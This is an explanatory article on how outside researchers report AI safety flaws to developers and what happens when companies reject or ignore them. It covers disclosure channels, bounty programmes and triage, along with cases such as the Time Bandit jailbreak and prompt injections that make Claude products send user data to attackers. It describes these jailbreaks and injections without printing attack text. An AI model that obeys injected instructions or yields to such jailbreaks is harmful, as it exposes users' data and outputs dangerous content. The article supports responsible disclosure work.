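# The psychological cost of reporting AI safety failures to companies that reject or ignore the report

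## Who reports AI safety failures from outside, and through which channels

People outside AI companies regularly find ways that AI systems fail or could be abused, and many of them tell the company privately before telling anyone else. The company may accept the report and fix the fault, or it may reject the report, send an automated reply, or not respond. The psychological cost of reporting is the effect of those last three outcomes on the person who sent the report, both at the time and later, when they find another fault and have to decide whether to report it.

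When a company receives a report, staff triage it, sorting it by validity, severity and the team that should act. The reporter then gets a reply or silence. A rejection is an explicit reply that the company will not treat the report as a valid or eligible flaw. Silence includes an automated answer, or an acknowledgement with no follow-up. Either outcome affects the reporter and influences whether they report again, publish or stop looking. No published study appears to have measured the mental health of people who report AI flaws, so evidence on these effects and decisions has to come partly from software security researchers and employee whistleblowers. The earlier steps are better documented because companies publish their rules and some people who report AI flaws have written about using them.

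### The people who report

An external researcher tests an AI system without being employed or contracted by its developer. The researcher tries many inputs, notes where the system does something its developer forbids, checks whether the failure recurs, and writes it up so that a stranger could reproduce it.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which compared twelve reporting systems and consulted 49 experts, argues that developers need outside reports because they cannot find every critical flaw themselves, especially once customers use a system in settings that nobody considered during development. With outsiders involved, more people look for flaws and find them faster, and they bring subject knowledge that a software company may lack. They are also independent, which matters because the developer has something to lose from a bad result. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken.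 Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) points out that companies like to advertise models that withstood outside testing, and so have a reason to play down a successful attack. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models before release. Both are well informed because they have reported flaws to developers, but they are not neutral, since they are also campaigning for better channels.

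Contracted testers do similar work by agreement. In late 2026 OpenAI brought in the security firm Cathedral Systems to help test its infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'*. Such testers know whom to contact, and they presumably risk losing the next contract. Still, in Gleave's experience, developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe a finding is, set the timetable for repairs themselves and do not guarantee that they will act.

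An employee who reports the same flaw internally risks losing their salary and perhaps their career. Ordinary users who report a bad answer they come across risk very little, and they have usually put little time or effort into it.

External researchers risk less than employees do, but they also have less support than contractors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that probing for harmful output breaks developers' usage policies, so reporting a failure also means admitting to a violation. Safe harbour, a promise not to sue, report or ban a researcher who follows stated good-faith rules, may not clearly cover this kind of testing. Researchers can lose their accounts and may face legal threats, and they have often spent a lot of unpaid time on a finding before anyone at the company knows about it.

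### Flaws, incidents and jailbreaks

The broadest word for what these people find is *flaw*, meaning a condition or behaviour that lets an AI system violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. For example, an AI assistant that manages a calendar has a flaw if it sometimes reads 4/3 as 4 March and sometimes as 3 April. Nobody attacked it, but it breaks the implied rule that appointments go on the right day.

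A *hazard* is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, such as an AI assistant confirming bookings without spelling out the month. An *incident* is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation, such as someone missing a haircut as a result.

Longpre and colleagues define *vulnerability* and *hazard* in the same words, treating *hazard* as the safety engineers' term and *vulnerability* as the security staff's. A narrower sense of *vulnerability*, a flaw that an attacker could exploit, is more useful for following a report through a company. For example, an AI assistant has a vulnerability if a stranger's meeting invitation could make it rename every appointment "lunch".

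A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block, such as a message that gets a children's story app to print a mild swear word. Most jailbreaks work only for particular questions. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) defines a *universal jailbreak* as one that reliably draws out forbidden answers across a wide range of prompts. The message to the story app would be universal if it also made the app give away the quiz answers, tell ghost stories and do nearly everything else it should refuse. Companies worry most about universal jailbreaks because a single technique can produce many kinds of forbidden output.

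### Why harmful output and leaked data go to different teams

If a chatbot shows one customer another customer's messages, the cause is usually in the code. An engineer can reproduce the leak, change the code and check that the leak has stopped. For decades, software companies have had security teams and reporting routines for such bugs, and AI companies adopted them.

Harmful output comes from a model's training rather than from a particular piece of code, so changing it may mean retraining the model or adjusting the filters around it. OpenAI says it excludes model safety issues from its security bug bounty, a programme that pays for accepted reports, because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. It directs reports of these issues to a separate form. Google has taken a similar position, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave,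 who dispute it because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples.

The boundary between security vulnerabilities and other model flaws is partly a choice, and organisations draw it differently. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, an independent evaluator of AI systems, counts a finding as a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious actors could soon do concrete harm with it, and a specific, feasible fix exists. Universal jailbreaks and severe weaknesses in offensive cyber or biology meet that test. Most other model behaviour falls into a second class, behavioural flaws. OpenAI's security bounty would reject a universal jailbreak that Transluce would handle much like a conventional software vulnerability.

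Some findings are both safety and security problems, however the two are defined. For example, hidden text on a web page may hijack an AI agent and make it send out its user's data, which is both odd model behaviour and a data leak. OpenAI's safety and security teams both triage reports to its newer safety bounty, and they may transfer reports between the safety and security programmes (OpenAI, 2026). Elsewhere, reporters have to choose the channel themselves, and a company may reject a real finding because it was sent to the wrong one.

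### Seven places to send a report

The simplest channel is a security inbox. OpenAI, for example, lists an email address and a link to its bounty program in a contact file on its website, where security researchers know to look. Reports sent this way are meant for security staff. The response a reporter gets depends on whether the company has promised anything.

Some companies publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which explains how to report flaws and what the company promises in return. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, a reporter can expect an acknowledgement within three business days, an evaluation, confirmation if the vulnerability is real, and credit in any public notice. OpenAI (2025) also aims to acknowledge security reports within three business days and to send updates when it has noteworthy news. Both companies exclude jailbreaks from these policies and direct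 reports of them elsewhere.

An open bounty program also offers payment. Companies usually run one through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, and the developer's staff make the final decision on severity and payment. In its security bounty, OpenAI promises a prompt first response and a detailed explanation if it downgrades a finding. It asks the reporter to keep the details confidential and aims to permit publication within 90 days. Only the first person to report a given vulnerability can expect credit. Payment may be rarer than the advertised sums suggest. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded six vulnerabilities in total, with a recent average payout of $250. The post suggests that robust systems are the most likely explanation for these low figures, but adds that outsiders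 cannot tell because OpenAI does not publish which reports it refused or why.

Invitation-only bounties cover the most dangerous jailbreaks. Applicants describe their experience and, if accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement that forbids them to reveal their findings without consent, even jailbreaks that Anthropic has already resolved. Specialists check the model's answers to a fixed set of harmful questions, and Anthropic grades those answers with an internal rubric. Participants may expect a reward and, at Anthropic, a free version of the model to test.

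Users can also report failures through the feedback button inside the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's, which lets a user give a response a thumbs-down and label it unsafe. The user receives no acknowledgement and cannot tell whether a person reads the report, who that person is, or whether anyone acts on it. Each report also covers a single response, which leaves no room to describe a method that works on hundreds of them.

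Two further channels lie outside the companies. One is a coordinator, a third party that passes reports to the companies concerned and manages publication. CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has done this for software since 1988. Its staff read the report and contact the affected vendors. The reporter keeps the finding private for a limited period, called the embargo, and CERT/CC then publishes an advisory. A coordinator is useful when a flaw affects several developers, because the reporter would otherwise have to write to each of them. However, reporting this way takes more effort at the start. Longpre and colleagues counted 13 required fields on CERT/CC's form and four on the form for OpenAI's security bounty.

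An incident database, such as the AI Incident Database, collects accounts of AI failures for the public record. Its editors read submissions, and the reporter may expect an entry that researchers and journalists can find, but not necessarily a repair. According to the comparison by Longpre and colleagues, the AI Incident Database publishes what it receives but does not coordinate with other organisations, so the developer may never hear of the report from the database.

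These channels help only people who know about them, and many of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues spoke to had not heard of the ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. Even fewer knew of the coordinators. Only three of the twelve systems allow anonymous reports: Anthropic's HackerOne form, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database.

### OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI at the end of 2026

Paid channels for reporting safety flaws are very new. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), which covered Anthropic's first test of such a channel, reported that in August 2024 no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbot output. Two years later, the five large American developers differ a good deal. The account below relies mainly on the companies' own rules for OpenAI and Anthropic. For Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI),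 it relies on Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who described the position on 3 August 2026, with details on Google from Longpre and colleagues and the Effective Altruism Forum post.

| Developer | Security flaws | Jailbreaks and other harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Open bounty | Open safety bounty for hijacked agents and similar abuse, jailbreaks excluded; private biology bounty under NDA; web form for other model issues |
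| Anthropic | Bounty on HackerOne | Private biology bounty under NDA; public form for universal biology jailbreaks; cyber jailbreak programme for one model, without NDA; e-mail for the rest |
| Google | Open bounty, including attacks on AI products, up to $20,000 | Feedback button and a form for legal complaints |
| Meta | Programme for conventional security flaws, jailbreaks and model content excluded | No concrete route |
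| xAI | Bounty, model issues excluded | A safety mailbox |

The latest change came in November 2026, when OpenAI raised its security bounties. A critical vulnerability in a core product can now earn a base bounty of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one can earn up to $172,000 with bonuses (Help Net Security, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026). In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak in biology to $50,000 and made the temporary programme ongoing. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for an equivalent jailbreak.

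Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to a form where anyone may submit a universal jailbreak that elicits information on biological threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore slightly overstate the problem when they write that a researcher outside these private bounties has nowhere safe to send developers a jailbreak for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It is less certain what reporters get in return. When Anthropic launched the form in 2025, it promised to contact reporters within seven days if their submissions succeeded, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. On those terms, a reporter whose submission failed might hear nothing and would have no way to know whether anyone had read it.

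The cyber programme is the most open. Anthropic launched it on HackerOne for its model Claude Fable 5 and published a draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks, from informational to critical. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone may submit, unpaid and without an NDA, may publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and may warn other developers. They attribute the contrast with biology to outside pressure, after the US government reportedly prompted the suspension of access to the model. That may be right, but another possible reason for secrecy in biology is that a leaked recipe can't be fixed with a patch, as software can after an exploit leaks.

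A researcher with a jailbreak that fits none of the special programmes has to report it through a form, a button or an email address. Anthropic has published two different email addresses for jailbreaks, one in its disclosure policy, last updated in February 2025, and another in the bounty rules it posted in May 2026. In their commitments on security vulnerabilities, both documents set a three-day target for acknowledging a report, but neither sets a deadline for answering jailbreak reports sent by email.

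## How a company comes to reject or ignore a report

AI developers publish little about how their staff triage reports, so most of the evidence comes from people who receive reports about ordinary software. *People were not happy when admitting mistakes* (Rivera Pérez, Tjin Tjoen Jin and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 security professionals at 15 organisations, most of them in the Netherlands. *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (Ayala, Ngo and Garcia, 2024) draws on surveys of and interviews with maintainers, the people who look after open-source software. Most of those maintainers had no security background, and many of their projects had no funding.

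### The path through triage

At the organisations in the interviews, staff usually acknowledge a report first and check that the claim is plausible and has enough evidence. They then try to reproduce the flaw, assess the harm it could do in their own systems, grade its severity and pass it to the team that owns the product. That team repairs the flaw or finds a workaround, and the company tells its customers. Some organisations pay a bounty platform to make the first check. One security engineer told Rivera Pérez and colleagues that the platform's verdict was right about nine times out of ten, and that outside reviewers sometimes misjudged severity because they didn't know the company well enough.

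Suppose a researcher finds that hidden text on a web page can make an AI travel assistant email a user's itinerary to a stranger. This is a prompt injection, an attack that uses text an AI system reads to control what the system does. The company could come to reject or ignore even an accurate report of it in eight ways.

The researcher may have used the wrong channel. The itinerary report could belong to either the security team or the safety team. Even within one channel, staff at large organisations told Rivera Pérez and colleagues that they struggle to work out which business unit is responsible for a product. The company may refer the researcher to another address, or the researcher may hear nothing if nobody forwards the report.

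A company may also reject a report because it is out of scope, meaning that it concerns a system or kind of flaw the company's programme doesn't cover. Such reports usually get a short refusal. The code-hosting company GitHub closes reports in excluded categories as "Not Applicable", according to *Raising the bar*, a post about its bounty programme. That label can lower the researcher's standing on HackerOne, the platform that hosts the programme.

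If someone else reported the flaw first, the report is a duplicate, and the researcher normally gets neither payment nor credit. One maintainer told Ayala and colleagues that the best way to deal with duplicates is to ignore them. Others acknowledge duplicates and mark them "Informative", because ignoring them tends to bring in more duplicates. Another maintainer had to mark a careful report with code and screenshots as a duplicate because a less detailed one had arrived earlier. The second researcher usually can't see the first report, so they have to trust the reviewer's decision.

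Sometimes staff cannot reproduce the flaw. Maintainers blamed missing steps, a corrupt screenshot and tools they could not get. AI flaws can be harder to reproduce because a model may respond differently to the same input each time. The travel assistant might not act on the hidden text the one time a reviewer tries it. The researcher then receives a request for more evidence or a notice that the case is closed.

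Staff may also agree that the attack works but regard it as intended behaviour, since a travel assistant, for example, is supposed to read web pages and send emails. GitHub considers prompt injection the user's responsibility if the user chose to give the AI tool the malicious content. It acknowledges that many such reports are well written and technically accurate, so a researcher's only mistake may be about what the company counts as a vulnerability.

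Staff may accept a report but give the flaw a low severity grade. One participant in the interviews said that a vulnerability with the maximum score of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale, could be a zero at their company because of how it uses the affected component. The reporter may see a downgrade, a smaller reward or a long wait. GitHub now sends branded merchandise instead of money when a low-risk report leads to a fix.

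The company may fix the flaw without telling anyone. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) describes a large study which found that open-source developers made a substantial fraction of security fixes without a public record or coordinated disclosure. It is unclear how many of those fixes followed an outside report. A routine update to an AI system's model or filters could also stop an attack by accident. Either way, the researcher only notices that the attack has stopped working.

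Finally, nobody may read the report. A security officer told Rivera Pérez and colleagues that smaller organisations can lose a report in the spam folder or delete it without assessing it properly. The researcher gets no reply, or an automated one like the one xAI sent Barton-Cooper, which does not show whether a person opened the message.

Many of these outcomes look the same to the reporter. Silence could mean that the report went to the wrong team, that a maintainer ignored it as a duplicate, that an engineer quietly fixed the flaw or that the message went to spam. If the researcher repeats the attack and it still works, the company may have ignored the report or may still be working on a difficult repair. Labels can be unclear too. "Informative" can mean that a report was a duplicate, but a reporter could easily think it means the finding was trivial. Researchers who study disclosure have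 the same problem. Rivera Pérez and colleagues cite work by van Hove and co-authors in which roughly half of the vulnerabilities reported to organisations with formal disclosure policies were still "unanswered or unresolved" after 90 days.

### What AI vendors agree to look at

A company can exclude a report before anyone sends it by giving its disclosure policy a narrow scope. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, from model developers to makers of apps and data-science tools. The researchers took the vendors from product lists by the market research firm Gartner and searched for their policies in security contact files, on bounty platforms and on the web. They found 168 documents, 48 of which mentioned AI vulnerabilities, and sorted the AI passages in those 48 by theme. Two of the researchers independently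 coded a sample of 100 passages and largely agreed. The researchers also used archived copies to track changes up to August 2025.

Altogether, 64% of the vendors had some channel for reports and 40% ran a bounty, but only 18% named AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Among model developers, about half named AI vulnerabilities or products, and only 8% had no channel.

The table gives the number of times that policies put some common kinds of AI flaw in or out of scope.

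| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data that should be private | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model by studying its answers (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False statements presented as fact (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but vendors clearly prefer reports of flaws that they can describe as a breach of security. Nearly all of them also accept reports of model extraction, perhaps because they want to protect their own property. A researcher who finds that a model gives dangerous answers is much less likely to have the report accepted. Only 5% of all the vendors accept reports about content problems such as toxic or false output, although these problems made up 41% of the incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to vendors in their sample. The incidents came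 from a public database that relies heavily on news coverage, so that share probably overstates how common content problems are compared with technical flaws that companies fix quietly.

Many vendors gave reasons for their exclusions. Eight wanted evidence of a real effect on security, seven regarded the behaviour as expected, five objected that such flaws are hard to reproduce, and four considered the risk low. Two argued that they could not patch these flaws directly. A reviewer might close an individual report for most of the same reasons, but an exclusion applies them in advance to a whole category.

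Piao and colleagues divide the vendors into three profiles. The 46 "proactive" vendors (17%) explain how they handle AI flaws, although eight of them exclude such flaws from their formal programmes and offer an unpaid side channel instead. Another 115 vendors (44%) are "silent", which means they accept reports of flaws but their policies do not address AI. They may still respond to AI reports; Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has fixed prompt injection flaws even though its policy never mentions them. The remaining 103 (39%) are "restrictive". Only seven of these explicitly reject AI reports, and the other 96 have no reporting channel that the researchers could find.

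A proactive vendor can still reject or ignore a researcher's report. Google and Meta are both in the study's most supportive group, yet both exclude jailbreaks. The study placed OpenAI among the vendors with a side channel before the company opened its safety bounty. Piao and colleagues studied written policies, so they could not count how many reports each company accepted, refused or left unanswered.

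### The case for turning reports away

Many rejections are correct. A security specialist at a Spanish financial company told Rivera Pérez and colleagues that it receives about 2,000 outside reports a year, of which 100 are valid. A retailer's representative said that about 10% of 30 to 40 reports were valid. Eleven of the 17 maintainers whom Ayala and colleagues interviewed had received reports that overstated a flaw's severity, and seven had been sent reports of attacks that only worked if the attacker already had administrator privileges. An administrator can damage the software without exploiting a flaw, so it is usually sensible not to treat such a report as serious.

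Generative AI has made this sorting harder. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of why reviewers mark bounty reports invalid, describes machine-written submissions that look convincing but contain fabricated evidence. The best-known example of the resulting overload is curl, a free data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, says that more than 15% of submissions used to identify real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, while the number of reports doubled. According to Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports*, he once received seven reports in 16 hours, none of which identified a vulnerability. Bad reports used to be easy to spot, but the new ones were long, detailed and often slow to disprove. When he asked follow-up questions, some senders appeared to paste them into a chatbot and send back the answer. Curl stopped paying bounties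 in January 2026.

Other programmes responded by restricting who could send reports and how many. GitHub announced in *Next chapter* (2026) that researchers without an established record on HackerOne would get up to four initial submissions. It also introduced an invitation-only tier that pays at least $30,000 for a critical finding, compared with $10,000 in the public programme. The Internet Bug Bounty, a shared programme for widely used software, temporarily stopped taking reports, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026).

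Apple's restrictions show how such a filter can block researchers with real findings. Apple capped the number of reports a researcher can have open at once, and anyone who reaches the cap must wait 30 days. Bynario, a security company with a team of seven, had reported eight exploits to Apple the year before. With ChatGPT's help, it then found more than 50 in three weeks, and the cap initially blocked it from reporting five of them, according to Sims in *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*. At least one of the findings could give an attacker full control of a Mac and was worth up to $200,000 on the black market. Apple has since contacted Bynario, and researchers can ask for a higher limit, but the cap itself doesn't distinguish real findings from invented ones.

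The reports curl receives have also changed since it ended its bounty. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), the project still accepts unpaid reports, and Stenberg's team now spends several hours a day on good ones. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of bug reports in open-source projects, found that the share of reports involving AI rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Maintainers rejected about 24% of AI-generated reproducers, the material meant to demonstrate a bug, compared with 5% of the others. Valid reports take time to check, and the bugs take time to fix, so better submissions may leave a small team just as far behind.

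It is less certain how far overload excuses a large AI company. HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins told Computer Weekly that curl's experience looks different from that of many other programmes, because open-source projects often have small teams and little filtering of reports before they reach the people who validate them. HackerOne has a commercial interest in this view because it sells such filtering, but Rivera Pérez and colleagues also found that organisations coped better than they had feared. Submissions rose when a programme opened and then settled down, in one case to one or two a week. Their last interviews took place in January 2026, before much of that year's growth in submissions, and organisations with well-run programmes may have been more willing to take part. Even so, overload explains silence from volunteers much better than it explains silence from a developer with a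 paid safety team.

Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks apply even to accurate reports. In its first list of AI issues in and out of scope, Google (2023) excluded harmful uses that were already possible with other tools, such as getting an AI product to answer a harmful question when the answer is already online. It later created a separate reward programme for AI vulnerabilities, which excluded jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues. SecurityWeek reported that Google still wants to hear about these problems but considers a reward programme the wrong format for them. Google instead directs people to the reporting buttons inside its products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

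The reasoning is fairly strong. A bounty works well when one report leads to one repair and one payment. Jailbreaks don't fit that pattern, because someone can reword a blocked request in a huge number of ways, and many reports may describe the same weakness. Google has argued that complete mitigation may be infeasible and that content problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". If so, a large collection of failures from ordinary users might help its researchers more than individual reports whose senders are each waiting for a fix.

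The quick defences that Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to do not refute this, since a company can block one class of jailbreaks without solving the general problem. Google's claim, quoted by Piao and colleagues, that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" is weaker. It makes much less sense when a chatbot helps someone build a weapon than when it swears at them, because the victims of the weapon will be other people. Google's argument is also about whether to pay for reports and fix the problems, and a company can acknowledge a serious report without doing either.

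### Severity grades and legal risk

Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer two less flattering explanations for how companies treat reports. The first is that companies grade the severity of their own failures, often by rubrics that outsiders cannot see. This is well documented for the private biology bounties. Software companies also normally grade their own flaws, and the interviewees adjusted public scales such as CVSS to suit their own systems. But a reporter who disagrees with a CVSS score can look up how the scale works and dispute the score, which a secret rubric doesn't allow. Some companies do publish their criteria for AI. Microsoft has published a severity table for AI vulnerabilities, and Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on its public scale for cyber jailbreaks.

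The claim that companies deliberately grade the severity of reports too low is an inference. Developers have a reputational motive, and Gleave has seen them dispute severity, but showing a consistent bias would require a set of reports graded by both a company and an independent expert, which he and Barton-Cooper do not present. Reviewers can also disagree honestly. *From Reviewers' Lens* attributes some inconsistent judgments to differences in maintainers' security expertise.

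There is some direct evidence of defensiveness, though it comes from ordinary software. Seven of the maintainers Ayala and colleagues interviewed mentioned "software ego", an attachment to one's own project that makes criticism hard to take. One of them had felt attacked by a report. Three participants in a study by Rivera Pérez and colleagues described similar resistance inside their organisations, mostly from developers and lawyers. One recalled that people "were not happy when admitting mistakes". The researchers concluded that this resistance was limited and faded as programmes matured.

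The second explanation is fear of liability. If a company records that its model can help someone cause serious harm, and that harm later happens, a victim's lawyers could use the record to argue that the company knew and was negligent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that this fear could discourage developers from documenting risks. They also note that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI, then withdrew its support after a public backlash. From this they infer that a developer has a "perverse incentive" to leave a jailbreak report unacknowledged.

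The warning and the testimony show only that developers worry about liability. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not cite a case in which a company ignored a report for this reason. Ignoring a report to avoid liability would also be risky, because the unanswered email would remain on the company's server, and a court might judge the company harshly for receiving a warning and doing nothing. Four interview participants gave legal reasons for having a disclosure programme, and one of them believed that it reduced exposure to lawsuits.

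The same interviews suggest that lawyers also influence companies through ordinary caution. One participant described a legal team that was reluctant to publish information or promise timelines. Another, whose organisation had no disclosure programme, thought that having a written process and not following it was worse than having none. Such caution more convincingly explains vague promises and replies without reasons than reports that get no answer.

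## Cases of AI reports that were refused or went unanswered

In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, and there is no sign that a person at the company ever answered. He included screenshots of several answers that the model should have refused. Some of the evidence, which he redacted, showed clear guidance on building a chemical weapon. He wrote to xAI's safety mailbox, the right channel for a jailbreak, and got an automated reply. He had heard nothing else by August 2026, when he and Gleave published their account. They quote no explanation from xAI and don't say whether the jailbreak still worked. Barton-Cooper writes that he has experienced the inconsistent channels and opaque grading that independent researchers face, but he doesn't say how the silence affected him.

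Adam Gleave of FAR.AI gets further, in that developers listen to him, but they dispute how severe his findings are and promise no action. Even so, he and Barton-Cooper have had to approach people they knew on the relevant teams to get attention for a finding, an option most researchers don't have. Gleave doesn't name the developers or give dates, so outsiders cannot judge who was right about severity.

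### Silence from several developers at once

Annika Schoene and Cansu Canca, who work on responsible AI at Northeastern University, found in 2025 that chatbots would give detailed information about suicide and self-harm despite refusing at first. They emailed OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity, the four companies whose models had failed. After several attempts they had received only automated acknowledgements, according to Northeastern University's *New Northeastern research raises concerns over AI's handling of suicide-related questions* (2025). The article includes no explanation from any company.

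When Schoene and Canca tested chatbots again in 2026, most held up against repeated attempts to get past their safeguards on suicide and self-harm. The earlier warning may have contributed, but OpenAI had other reasons to act, because the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide had sued it in August 2025 and several more lawsuits followed. Because none of the companies replied, the researchers cannot tell whether their emails made a difference.

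The new tests covered eight chatbots and 16 conditions, and the safeguards failed much more often on subjects such as eating disorders and substance use. The researchers again tried repeatedly to contact the companies but got no response, according to Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*. The university's news service also got no answer before it published. OpenAI has written publicly that it has made "meaningful progress, but there's more to do", and Anthropic has written that it has trained Claude to approach such conversations with care.

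Schoene said in 2025 that the range of methods the chatbots offered had shocked her, and Canca called the speed and detail of the answers "very scary". Neither article quotes them on how it felt to get no reply. In 2026 Schoene said "the big question" was why companies had not extended their suicide safeguards to other conditions.

*Dark LLMs* (Fire, Elbazis and colleagues, 2025) describes a universal jailbreak that a group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel built on a method already public for more than seven months. It worked on nearly all the models they tested. The group contacted several leading developers, both directly and through bug bounties. Several never replied, and others said such flaws were outside the scope of their bounties and suggested another channel.

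The group published its findings in May 2025 and called the companies' response "underwhelming", but the paper contains nothing about the researchers' own state of mind. It also doesn't name the companies that stayed silent, give dates for the messages or indicate whether the group tried the other channels. Some developers may have already known the published method and regarded the report as a duplicate, though they could have told the researchers so in a one-line reply.

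### David Kuszmar's attempts to reach OpenAI

David Kuszmar is the only person in these cases who has publicly described severe distress after reporting. In November 2024, while studying how AI models make decisions, he came across a ChatGPT jailbreak that became known as Time Bandit. He tried to tell OpenAI but could not reach anyone, and was referred to the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd. He considered the finding too sensitive to report to a third party. He then contacted the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and other government agencies, but none helped.

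The security news site BleepingComputer interviewed him about those weeks, and Digit Patrox's *Time Bandit ChatGPT jailbreak bypasses safeguards on sensitive topics* reproduces the article. "Horror. Dismay. Disbelief," he said. "For weeks, it felt like I was physically being crushed to death." He also said he hurt all the time, in every part of his body, and felt an overwhelming urge to make someone who could act look at the evidence.

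BleepingComputer contacted OpenAI for him in December, also got no response, and then sent him to CERT/CC, the software coordination centre. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) records that the centre notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published its advisory on 30 January 2025, crediting Kuszmar. In a statement, OpenAI thanked him for disclosing his findings and said it was constantly working to make its models more robust, but did not explain why he had been unable to reach anyone.

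CERT/CC described the flaw as mitigated. At about the same time, BleepingComputer found that the jailbreak still worked, although ChatGPT now deleted some of the prompts. It also learned that OpenAI could not commit to a date for a full fix. Kuszmar therefore received acknowledgement and public credit before the flaw was fully fixed.

He prolonged the wait by choosing not to use Bugcrowd, but OpenAI's security bounty excludes model safety issues, so a report there could well have brought only a quick refusal. The effect of the silence is also hard to separate from his fear of what the jailbreak could do. He was already anxious when he first wrote to OpenAI, and grew more anxious as one organisation after another failed to help. His account fits the idea that silence made an existing fear worse, but it is one person's description, given to a journalist, and doesn't establish that silence alone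 would have made him ill.

Kuszmar later reported another jailbreak through the same centre. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) credits him with one of the two jailbreaks and another researcher, Jacob Liddle, with the other. The centre notified five developers on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published the advisory on 25 April. By then only DeepSeek had supplied a statement for it. X had had only 17 days to respond, but OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral had had seven weeks. According to the advisory, various vendors changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, so some of the companies that gave no statement may have acted on the report.

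In a reply dated 27 March, DeepSeek refused the report and explained why. The report included what looked like the model's internal parameters and its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions to the model. DeepSeek concluded that the model had made these up and that nothing had leaked. It therefore classed the finding as an ordinary jailbreak and promised to keep improving its safeguards. Outsiders can't check this conclusion, but someone who receives such an answer at least knows what the company looked at and which claim it rejected.

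### Two reports from one researcher to Anthropic

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, has more than once reported ways to steal data through Anthropic's products, with very different results. On 26 May 2025 he reported that an attacker could use prompt injection to make Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, send a user's data elsewhere. Anthropic's reviewers quickly rated the flaw 7.1 out of 10 on CVSS, or high severity. The company reported a fix 11 days later, on 6 June, and the flaw received a CVE number, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. In his post *Claude Code*, Rehberger gave the company's security team a "big shout-out" for acting quickly.

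On 25 October he reported another way to steal data, again through Anthropic's programme on HackerOne. It used the part of Claude that runs code for users. A malicious document could make Claude send private material, including earlier conversations, to an attacker. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as "explicitly out of scope" and said it was a model safety issue.

Rehberger disagreed and published his findings, leaving out the exact text of his attack. "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries," he wrote in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. Anthropic then told him that flaws of this kind were in scope and that it should not have closed the report. On 30 October, he added the correction to his post, along with the company's explanation that the closure was a "process hiccup" it would work on. SecurityWeek also reported that Anthropic reversed its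 position after he published. According to Techzine, Anthropic called the closure a mistake but said it had already publicly documented the risk.

The reversal did not lead to a prompt fix. In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor used the same weakness to take files through Claude Cowork, a newer Anthropic product for the general public. On 14 January, the software developer Simon Willison described the attack in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026). PromptArmor credited Rehberger with finding the flaw before Cowork existed, and wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged but not fixed it.

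Both of Rehberger's reports concerned prompt injection and stolen data, and in each he could name a specific change that would help. The difference seems to have been how the reviewer first classified the problem. A reporter has little influence over that decision, and an hour is a short time to consider it. Rehberger expresses disagreement in his post but does not mention distress. He had reported many such flaws before and had his own blog, so he had a practical way to contest the refusal.

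### When the company says the user is responsible

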